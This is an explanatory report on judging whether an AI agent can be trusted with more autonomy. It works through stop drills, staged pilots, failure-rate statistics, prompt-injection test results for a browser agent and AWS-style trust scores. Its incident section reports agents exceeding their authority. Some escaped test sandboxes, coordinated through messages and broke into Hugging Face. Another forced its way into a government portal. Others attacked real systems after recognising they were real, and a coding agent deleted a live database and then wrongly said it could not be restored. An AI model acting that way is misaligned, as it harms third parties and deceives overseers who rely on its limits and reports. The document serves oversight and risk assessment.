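Switching off the agent may not stop the payments. When the agent starts a task, the company's sign-in service may issue it a token, a piece of data that lets whoever holds it use the payment system for a fixed time. Suppose the token lasts an hour and the agent passes it, with a batch of refund requests, to another program that submits the payments. If staff then shut down the agent, the payment system will still accept the token until it expires, so the other program can continue making the refunds.

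OpenAI points out that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way, so a payment that passed its checks just before the token was cancelled may still go out. Staff therefore have to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and cancel any work waiting in other systems. Short-lived tokens reduce the damage if revocation fails. At ten refunds a minute, a token with an hour left allows up to 600 more refunds, compared with 50 for a token with five minutes left.

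A drill tests all of this together. The company can run one on a copy of its systems with imaginary money:

1. Testers make the agent start paying refunds that match no order, without warning the employee on duty.
2. The employee has to notice the alert, decide what it means and stop the agent.
3. Testers try to use the old token, and look for queued payments and other programs still working on the agent's behalf.
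4. They compare the time of the first wrongful refund, the alert, the decision to stop and the last payment in the ledger.

The time of the last payment matters most, because the control panel may show the agent as stopped before the payments end. The company should also test the switch on the live system, since a copy may differ from it. It should do this at a quiet time, with a few one-dollar refunds to its own card. OpenAI recommends that companies hold drills before they grant broad autonomy, and that they write down who responds and what must happen before the agent can restart.

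OpenAI's suggested drills include an attempted transfer of sensitive data. For the support desk, testers could have the agent send invented customer records to an address they control and count how many arrive before the transfer stops. At least one record would probably arrive even if the response were fast.

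## What pilots and operating records can show

Drills and laboratory tests rely on cases that testers wrote. In a pilot, the agent does real work with limited powers or for a limited group of customers, so it gets complaints that no tester thought of. The company keeps an operating record of what the agent did, what staff changed and what went wrong. If the support agent issues 500 refunds without a known mistake, the support team will cite them when it asks for the agent to have more authority.

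### Releasing an agent in stages

In the most cautious kind of pilot, the agent only observes. It reads real complaints and records what it would reply or refund, while staff handle every case. The company can then compare the agent's decisions with those of its staff, including on complaints that mix up two orders or leave out the order number. Where the decisions differ, a supervisor has to judge which was right, because staff make mistakes too. Customers never see the agent's replies, so the company learns nothing about how they would react.

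The support agent is already one stage further along, since it writes drafts that a person approves. If the software stores both the draft and the reply that was sent, the company can count how often reviewers change something important, such as an amount or an address. These edits show what the agent gets wrong in normal work. The company can use planted drafts to measure how careful the reviewers are.

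With limited live action, the agent acts alone within narrow bounds. The support company might allow refunds of up to $20, at most 50 a day, and only for parcels that the carrier reports as lost. Customers can now respond to what the agent does, and some may learn which complaints get a refund within seconds and make more of them. The invented customers in a laboratory test would not do this.

The company can then let the agent serve a growing share of its customers, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then all of them. As the share grows, rare cases turn up, and the staff who handle exceptions learn how many to expect. If the company picks the customers at random, it can compare their refunds and complaints with those of customers whom staff still serve in the same weeks. Without that comparison, it could mistake the effects of a holiday rush for a fault in the agent.

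The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), calls for benchmarks that close the gap between an agent's reliability in tests and in the real world. It recommends a gradual rollout, like that of a clinical trial, for products that may affect users' mental health. Clinical trials usually have rules for stopping early. The support company could adopt one too, such as ending the pilot if any customer's address reaches a stranger.

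### The release of Anthropic's browser agent

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's models read web pages, click and fill in forms using the user's own logins. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced a pilot in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of Anthropic's paid plans. Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude read an email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and it deleted the user's mail without asking.

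New safeguards reduced the attack success rate to 11.2%. In a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that people can't see, the rate fell from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental autonomous mode. In normal use, Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data.

Anthropic also blocked the agent from financial, adult and pirated-content sites, and looked for trusted testers whose work was not sensitive or critical to safety. It said internal tests couldn't reproduce the range of requests, websites and malicious content that people encounter. Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and struggled to imagine when it would be a good idea to release such an agent without completely reliable protection.

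Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record how quickly access then grew, from 1,000 people to every paying customer in under four months:

| Date | Who could use it | Some of what Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reading, clicking and moving between pages |
| September 16 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user changes tabs |
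| September 29 | The rest of the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs at once |
| November 24 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks; whole workflows after the user approves a plan |
| December 18 | All paid plans | Links to Claude's coding and desktop products; site controls for companies |

The notes include no safety results for the two September expansions. In November, Anthropic published results from tests against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.6% of the time with the pilot's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The rate was 2.4% for the faster Haiku 4.5, which had become the extension's default model in October. In December, Anthropic cited months of real-world testing but gave no new figures.

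A later test showed that customers had been using a product much easier to attack than the November result suggested. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) explains that the company retired its original test because no attack in it succeeded against its newest models, even without added safeguards, and replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers. On the new test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 succeeded 16.7% of the time, roughly twelve times the 1.4% rate that had supported the November expansion. The ratio is only approximate because the tests used different settings and grading.

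Current models do better on the harder test. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without added safeguards. With probes and a classifier that reviews each action, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. The rate for Fable 5 was 0.3%, and Anthropic judged all of those successes low severity.

Based on these results, Anthropic made the extension available on every paid plan in 2026 and let Claude approve its own actions when the classifier finds them safe. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes automatic approval as the default in the extension's main side panel. Claude can now open financial sites with the user's permission, but adult and pirated-content sites remain blocked. The guide still advises customers not to use the extension for financial accounts, medical information or work accounts containing sensitive company data. This advice is in tension with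 the launch announcement, which promotes the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals.

Anthropic's documents are also inconsistent about purchases. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts, or permanently deleting files or messages, whatever permission the user gives. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, an announcement from earlier in 2026, says that Claude asks before making a purchase. A company that depends on either limit should test it on its own account.

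The published case for each expansion consists almost entirely of attack tests. Anthropic says it adds successful attacks found through real-world monitoring to its training material, so the pilot probably improved the defences. But its announcements don't include how many attacks users encountered or how often Claude exceeded its instructions. Anthropic also gave Claude new powers at the same time as it added new users. Three months of users watching the agent work gave little information about scheduled tasks, which run by themselves.

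### How people supervise an agent as they gain experience

People supervising an agent change their habits during a long pilot. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this with data from late 2025 and early 2026. The data include whole sessions from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with about 500,000 sessions used for some of the analysis. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message, made by customers' own agents, but could not link those calls into sessions.

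The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping, how often users let it run without approving any actions, and how often they interrupted it. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then shortened somewhat.

People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. It therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

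Experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't establish that they catch more dangerous actions. Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who had bad experiences may also have given up long before their 750th session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the change, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or to stop Claude when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

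Watching and interrupting an AI system also suits programming better than customer support. A programmer can usually test code and discard it before anyone else uses it, but the support agent's email reaches the customer before an employee can object. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls as irreversible, but its example was sending an email to a customer, which would be the main part of the support agent's job.

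The same sample suggests that a person was involved in 73% of tool calls. That figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People were involved in only 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, where an agent's work was hardest to follow, compared with 87% on the simplest.

Anthropic believes that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But a 50% success rate is a poor reason to remove checks on payments, and Anthropic concedes that METR's figure and its own aren't directly comparable. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, who went from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session between August and December 2025 while Claude Code's success rate on their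 hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, though, and Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled at using it.

The support company should expect its reviewers to become more trusting as well, which is a reason to keep planting harmful drafts throughout a long pilot.

### The statistics of a clean record

Suppose the agent pays a fraction *p* of refunds wrongly, and the cases are independent. The chance that *n* refunds in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value for which this chance is 5%. When *n* is large, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

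| Refunds without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong refunds at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Up to 30 a day |
| 500 | 0.6% | Up to 6 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1 every ten days |

After 500 clean refunds, the true error rate could be zero, but it could also be high enough to produce six wrong refunds a day. With the $200 limit, those six would cost at most $1,200 a day, which the company might accept. Shorter records rule out very little. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* bases promotion on an agent's last 50 actions, but even 50 correct actions would be consistent with an error rate as high as about 6%.

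*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on self-driving cars, explains what the 95% means. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior belief, formed before the pilot, about how reliable the system is. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on this prior belief.

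In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that an observer with no prior view of a system's reliability should, after any period without a failure, expect an even chance of a failure within another period of the same length. Applied to the support desk, 500 correct refunds give roughly even odds that the next 500 will include a wrong one. At 1,000 refunds a day, the next 500 would take half a day.

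Equipment such as flight controls was usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An assessor with no prior belief about its reliability would need to see about a billion hours of failure-free operation to expect a billion more, which is over 114,000 years for one machine. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. In one set of test data, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, because the frequent faults showed up first and the remaining ones were rare.

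A refund desk doesn't need the reliability of an aircraft, but demonstrating that its agent is reliable enough can still take a long time. If the company wants evidence of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 before the agent sends replies alone, it needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. That takes a month at 1,000 cases a day, but 600 days in a pilot limited to 50 a day.

An observation-only pilot can supply enough cases sooner, because the agent can process every complaint without harming anyone. But the company then has to check 30,000 decisions. Software can detect a stranger's address in a proposed reply, but deciding whether a refund was fair often needs a person. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point about simulations that are easy to run in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Once a company can run enough tests, the main doubt is whether it can trust its method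 of judging the results.

A record with one failure is still useful. One wrong refund in 500 cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%, and the company would need about 790 cases in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.6%.

A common alternative is to fix the fault and restart the count at zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) questions whether it is cautious to ignore the earlier record in this way. If the fixes don't work and the true failure rate stays at 0.6%, each attempt has about a 5% chance of reaching 500 clean refunds. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one reaches 500 is about 40%. The company should therefore report every attempt, including those it abandoned.

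### When a clean record misleads

These calculations assume that the pilot resembled the work the agent will do next, but wider deployment may draw attackers that the pilot did not. An agent limited to 50 refunds of $20 a day can lose at most $1,000 a day, so few thieves would bother to study it. More would try if it paid $200 at a time to anyone who writes in. A record without attacks measures only the agent's mistakes with honest customers and ordinary cheats, and provides no evidence about prompt injection. Even if the record included 20 attacks and all of them failed, the upper bound on the attack success rate would still be about 14%.

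The pilot's cases may also have been easier than usual. A manager who wants the pilot to go well might send the agent only simple complaints and leave the disputes to staff. Suppose that 10% of all complaints are difficult, but only ten of the pilot's 500 were. The upper bound on the error rate for difficult cases is then about 26%. At full volume, the agent would handle 100 difficult complaints a day and could get up to 26 wrong, although the overall record suggested no more than six errors a day across all complaints.

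Similar cases provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. If one lost shipment produced 400 of the 500 complaints, the agent made nearly the same decision 400 times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when a cautious assessor can't rule out such links between cases, further runs without failure can eventually reduce their confidence. A long streak might come from a flawed system that keeps meeting situations it can handle. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conditions under which allowing for these links makes little difference. Whether it matters depends on what the assessor knew beforehand, so the company should record how varied its cases were as well as how many it had.

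People may have corrected the agent's errors without recording them. If 4% of its drafts contain a serious mistake and reviewers fix nine out of ten of those, the record of sent mail will show a failure rate of only 0.4%. Without the reviewers, the rate would be 4%, or 40 bad replies a day if the agent sends 1,000.

Other errors go undiscovered because customers who receive too much money rarely complain. The company can have someone audit a random sample of refunds, but the bound then depends on the sample size. Checking 100 of the 500 and finding no errors gives a bound of 3%, not 0.6%. Auditors will also find refunds they can't confidently classify. For these, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends using whichever possible classification supports the least confidence in the system.

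Finally, the agent may have changed during the pilot. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence returns only after the repaired software has run for a long time. An AI agent's supplier may replace the model, or a manager may edit the instructions or add a tool. Claude in Chrome switched its default model to Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, and then, 16 days later, to Haiku 4.5. If three versions of the support company's agent issued the 500 clean refunds, and the present version issued only the last 150, the bound for the present version is 2%, or up to 20 wrong refunds a day.

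## What incidents and surveys can show

A pilot of a few thousand cases can easily miss a rare but serious failure. Reports from other organisations that have already had such failures can help an assessor spot a boundary that looks sound but isn't.

Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 are worth comparing. In four of them, an AI agent exceeded its authority without any outsider telling it to. In the fifth, thieves used an AI product's credentials.

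### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one it never meant to release. The agents ran in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes and were supposed to work independently, without internet access. But they could install software from a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents exploited flaws in this service to get online and leave messages for one another. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They obtained some private data and many credentials.

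The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. One agent recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part.

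OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. A team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant these signs were. They repaired the shared service, the tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents were online again. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs.

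OpenAI's monitoring of its agents' reasoning did not cover these tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because after the incident OpenAI improved its monitoring to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved.

The incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, happened a month earlier, on June 18, although OpenAI discovered it later. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI agent was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent could use the internet, and a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, published statistics on the subject. Information Age's *OpenAI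 agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, who said the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the site refused it some information. The agent read non-public files. Australian officials said that individual claims and personal information were on separate systems, so the separation limited the harm after the site's own defences failed.

The third report came from Anthropic, which began checking its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Claude's task was to find hidden information on the networks of fictional companies. Its instructions described an offline simulation, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude broke into real systems belonging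 to a total of three organisations.

One of the fictional companies shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.

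Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the early part of each run, when Claude was acting on a false belief that its testers had given it. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that the belief was false. Only the newest model stopped, but that was a single run, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from it.

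All three of these cases involved AI laboratories, and two involved hacking tests, but an agent has also caused damage in ordinary business. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his account, he had told the agent to make no changes without permission, and it deleted his live database anyway. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically. The agent's account had permission to delete the data, so it didn't need to exploit any flaw.

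### Stolen authority

Businesses had connected Salesloft's chatbot Drift to the systems that held their sales records. In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens from those connections to copy customers' data, and the systems accepted the tokens because they were genuine. The theft of the tokens involved no misconduct by a model.

| Incident | Access the system had | Authority intended | Boundary people relied on | Access changed afterwards |
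|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Isolated computers and a shared software service | Solve test tasks inside the sandbox | The sandbox | OpenAI isolated its sandboxes further and restricted internet access |
| Medicare portal | The internet, for a research task | Collect published figures | The website's refusals | OpenAI restricted network access; Services Australia took the site offline |
| Anthropic's tests | Test machines that were online by mistake | Attack fictional targets | The belief that the machines were offline | Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests while it investigated |
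| Replit | A live database | Make changes with the owner's permission | An instruction to the agent | Replit began separating development databases from live ones |
| Drift | Customers' sales systems | Exchange sales data for those customers | The secrecy of the tokens | Salesloft and Salesforce, which hosted the records, revoked the tokens |

Theft and overreach call for different conditions before an agent gets more access. A better-behaved model would not have protected Drift customers from credential theft. To guard against theft, the support company should ask how much access each credential gives, how long it lasts and how quickly the supplier can revoke it. The company could also have the payment system accept the agent's credential only from the company's own server. That would stop a thief from using the credential elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop the agent from making wrongful refunds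 from the right server.

To assess overreach, it helps to look at what the agent does when it can't finish its task. The Hugging Face agents were mostly stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and the Medicare website had refused the agent's requests. In five of Anthropic's six runs, Claude had trouble reaching its intended target before it went after a real one. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken or impossible. The support company can make stopping easier by letting the agent pass a case to staff and counting that as an acceptable result. If the company judges the agent only by the share of complaints the agent resolves, every handover counts as a failure.

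The company should also check each boundary directly. Replit's customer relied on an instruction, and Anthropic relied on an untested belief about a network. OpenAI has disclosed a similar incident with its own models at Irregular, again in tests meant to be offline. A tester could have tried to open an outside web page from one of the test machines before the first run.

### How an incident becomes public

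Before anyone outside can learn of an incident, somebody has to notice it, understand it and decide to report it. The Medicare incident almost remained unknown. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from government documents:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the website |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident internally |
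| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and take the website offline |

The website stayed up for 88 days after the break-in, and OpenAI knew about the incident for the last 34. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more before it informed anyone, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Similarly, neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed Claude's activity.

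First accounts of an incident can also change. In its email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, according to Anews, the company said the agent had accessed them. An assessor relying on an incident report should check for later versions, particularly when the first one includes claims about what the system did not access.

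Developers have much discretion over what they publish. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose the takeover. OpenAI later said this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other episodes only after outsiders made them public.

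In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers cases where a model departs from its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can now flag a case, and safety staff assess whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a little more investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify an outside party, have no fixed deadline, so the most serious incidents could take the longest to appear. The framework is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier disclosures, which the company called "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

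Outside investigators can correct some of this, as far as developers give them access. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' conduct in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could redact their findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This assurance is useful, but readers still can't examine the underlying records.

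According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the training data and the ability to run the models involved. Without such access, outsiders largely have to accept the developer's explanation of why its model misbehaved, and the developer has a commercial interest in that explanation.

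### Why incidents don't give a rate

To calculate how often agents cause harm, an assessor needs the number of harmful runs and the total number of runs. Incident reports give an incomplete count of harmful runs and usually no total, because nobody publishes reports of runs that go well. The Business Times notes OpenAI's warning that its published cases don't indicate how common the behaviour is.

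Anthropic is a partial exception because it published the total number of runs it reviewed. Of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six came from the one scenario with the unlucky company name, and without that coincidence the rate might have been about one in 70,000. Anthropic has since investigated a fourth incident, so its first count may also have been too low. The runs were hacking exercises without the safeguards that customers get, so the rate can't be applied to an agent that issues refunds.

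OpenAI's larger numbers are even harder to interpret. It had notified more than 100 organisations by early October 2026, and its review covered billions of runs. Dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless, since one run can affect several organisations and many runs can affect the same one. The search was also unfinished. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was going back through tests to November 2025 and spending over $500,000 a day on the work. Few businesses could afford to search their own records so thoroughly, and many don't keep enough records to do so.

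Laboratories are probably overrepresented among the known cases because they store what their agents did, often including the model's written reasoning, and since July 2026 they have had strong reasons to look. A support agent that sends a customer's address to the wrong person may leave no trace that anyone checks. On the other hand, the laboratories had removed protections that ordinary products keep. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has enough data to say which is larger.

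The dates of reports can also mislead. The first of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and the Medicare one in June, but both became public only after the Hugging Face attack prompted the two companies to search their records. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a sudden increase in late summer, but much of that increase would come from people looking harder.

Public databases can also miss incidents. The AI Incident Database describes a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that collects incidents automatically from the news, so it counts only what journalists cover. One of the database's own entries concerns a privacy breach involving ChatGPT in New South Wales, Australia. The breach happened in March 2025, but the responsible agency didn't disclose it publicly until October. A company that searched the news before then for problems with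 that kind of use would have missed it.

An incident is still strong evidence that a particular failure can happen. Suppose the support company finds the same arrangement in its own systems, such as an account that can delete live records, with the company relying on an instruction to stop the agent from doing so. It doesn't need to know how often the failure happens to justify changing the account. But the company can conclude very little from finding no published incident involving refund agents.

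### What security managers report

Surveys reach organisations that never publish an incident report. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Their answers included:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| They let AI take decisions and actions that needed a person's approval a year ago | 70% |
| They have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
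| They can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| They deployed AI tools before the right safeguards were in place | 62% |
| Defining what an agent is permitted to do is one of their two main controls | About 25% |

Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, interprets the results in the article. Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to one another, so it benefits if readers conclude that companies should restrict their agents with controls outside the agents themselves. That advice agrees with what the incidents suggest, but Illumio's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at what the survey questions measured.

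The 70% figure doesn't show how much authority these organisations have given AI agents, because a company that lets an agent reset passwords and one that lets it change production systems could both answer yes. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work. This is more worrying, though it describes what they would allow and not necessarily what they have done.

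The difference between the 84% of respondents who claimed visibility and the 49% who could audit every action is more informative. It means that at least 35% claimed visibility but could not audit every action. Both answers can be true, because a manager may see which databases an agent opens without seeing what it does there. But after a wrongful disclosure, the company would need a record of what the agent did in those databases to find out whose data was disclosed and to whom.

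Defining permitted actions came last among the main controls, behind human oversight, outside containment and guardrails (instructions and constraints built into the AI itself). Yet most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Respondents could name only two controls, so some of the three-quarters who didn't name permitted actions may still have a list of them and rank it lower. Nandakumara's explanation is that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". The survey can't confirm this because it didn't track what respondents did later. Still, the explanation is a plausible account of what could happen to the support agent's oversized database permission.

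Three in four organisations also reported at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter said that an agent had connected to a system without approval, and similar shares said that one had accessed data it shouldn't have seen or taken an action nobody had approved. These are shares of organisations, not of agents or tasks, so a company with one stray connection in a million tasks counts the same as a company with one every day. The true share could be higher than three in four, because half the respondents can't audit everything their agents do and may have missed problems. It could also be lower if respondents counted warning signs too loosely.

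A sample of 1,100 has a margin of error of about three percentage points if the respondents are randomly selected. That margin accounts only for chance differences in who was asked, not for managers who believe they have an audit trail but have never tried to use it. The support company can test its own audit trail by picking ten of last month's replies and trying to establish, from the logs alone, which records the agent opened for each one and what the reviewer changed.

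## How the evidence is combined into a decision

The support company now has evidence of several kinds, and it doesn't all point the same way. Suppose these are the findings:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Map of attack paths | The database account can open every customer's record, and only the employee who reads each draft keeps that data from a stranger |
| Adversarial test | 4 of 1,000 attack emails worked. Three put another customer's address in a draft, and one made the agent request a refund for an order that never existed |
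| Tests of the controls | The payment system refused that refund and every other forbidden one, including second payments that would have taken an order past $200 |
| Stop drill | The last payment left 12 minutes after the first wrongful one |
| Pilot | In 60 days, the agent paid 3,000 refunds of up to $20 for lost parcels. Auditors checked them all and found no mistakes. Reviewers corrected serious errors in 24 of its 3,000 draft replies |

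The support team will cite the pilot, and a security manager will cite the attack emails. The company needs a rule for combining these findings, and it should choose the rule before the results arrive, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick a rule that gives the answer they want. The main options are weighted scores, readiness levels, gates and safety cases.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score turns each kind of evidence into a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. AWS uses one in a design called graduated autonomy, where an agent gains permissions as its record improves. Software calculates a score from 0 to 100 over the agent's last 50 actions, using five measures:

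| Measure | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Completing tasks correctly |
| Safety | 20% | Respecting boundaries, detecting hostile content and using only permitted tools |
| Consistency | 20% | Using tools in a predictable pattern |
| Compliance | 20% | Reasoning before acting and keeping to the guardrails |
| Efficiency | 15% | Avoiding needless retries and waste |

The total puts the agent in one of four tiers:

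| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only, with two tools visible |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; people review anomalies |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access; people audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it needs a score five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50-action window, so entering T4 takes a score of 96. It moves down when its score falls below the bottom of its current tier. The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from moving up and down repeatedly. The system demotes an agent immediately if it detects prompt injection or if the agent's safety measure falls below a separate floor, and good results on other measures can't offset a low safety result. AWS doesn't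 suggest a number for this floor.

A company with several hundred agents can't hold a meeting whenever one behaves differently, but software can update an agent's score after every action. AWS notes that an accurate agent may become unreliable within a day because someone changed its prompt or model. When the score drops to a lower tier, a gateway between the agent and its tools blocks the actions that tier forbids. Human reviewers' decisions also count, which works only if reviewers read what they approve. If they reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety measure can't exceed 70.

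The weights determine which strengths can make up for which weaknesses. Under AWS's weights, a 20-point gain in efficiency adds three points to the total, enough to cancel a 15-point fall in compliance. Few security managers would accept that trade if asked directly. AWS offers its weights and tier boundaries as a starting template and reports no data showing that they predict harm.

Promotion also relies on evidence from easier work. An agent in T1 can only read, so a good record there is little evidence of how it will behave when it can write. Fifty actions can also go by quickly, since an agent that issues 1,000 refunds spread evenly over a day completes fifty in 72 minutes.

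### A high score with an open path

If AWS had no safety floor, an agent with perfect marks on the other four measures and zero for safety would score 80, enough to stay in T3. The floor prevents that, but it doesn't detect a dangerous path that nobody has used yet.

Suppose the support agent scores 100 for accuracy, 98 for safety, 96 for consistency, 96 for compliance and 90 for efficiency. Its weighted total is 25 + 19.6 + 19.2 + 19.2 + 13.5 = 96.5, which qualifies it for T4. But its database account can open every customer's record. This doesn't affect the scores, because they come from 50 ordinary cases, none of which included a message from an attacker. Promotion to T4 would remove the reviewer, who is the only safeguard against a stranger getting those records.

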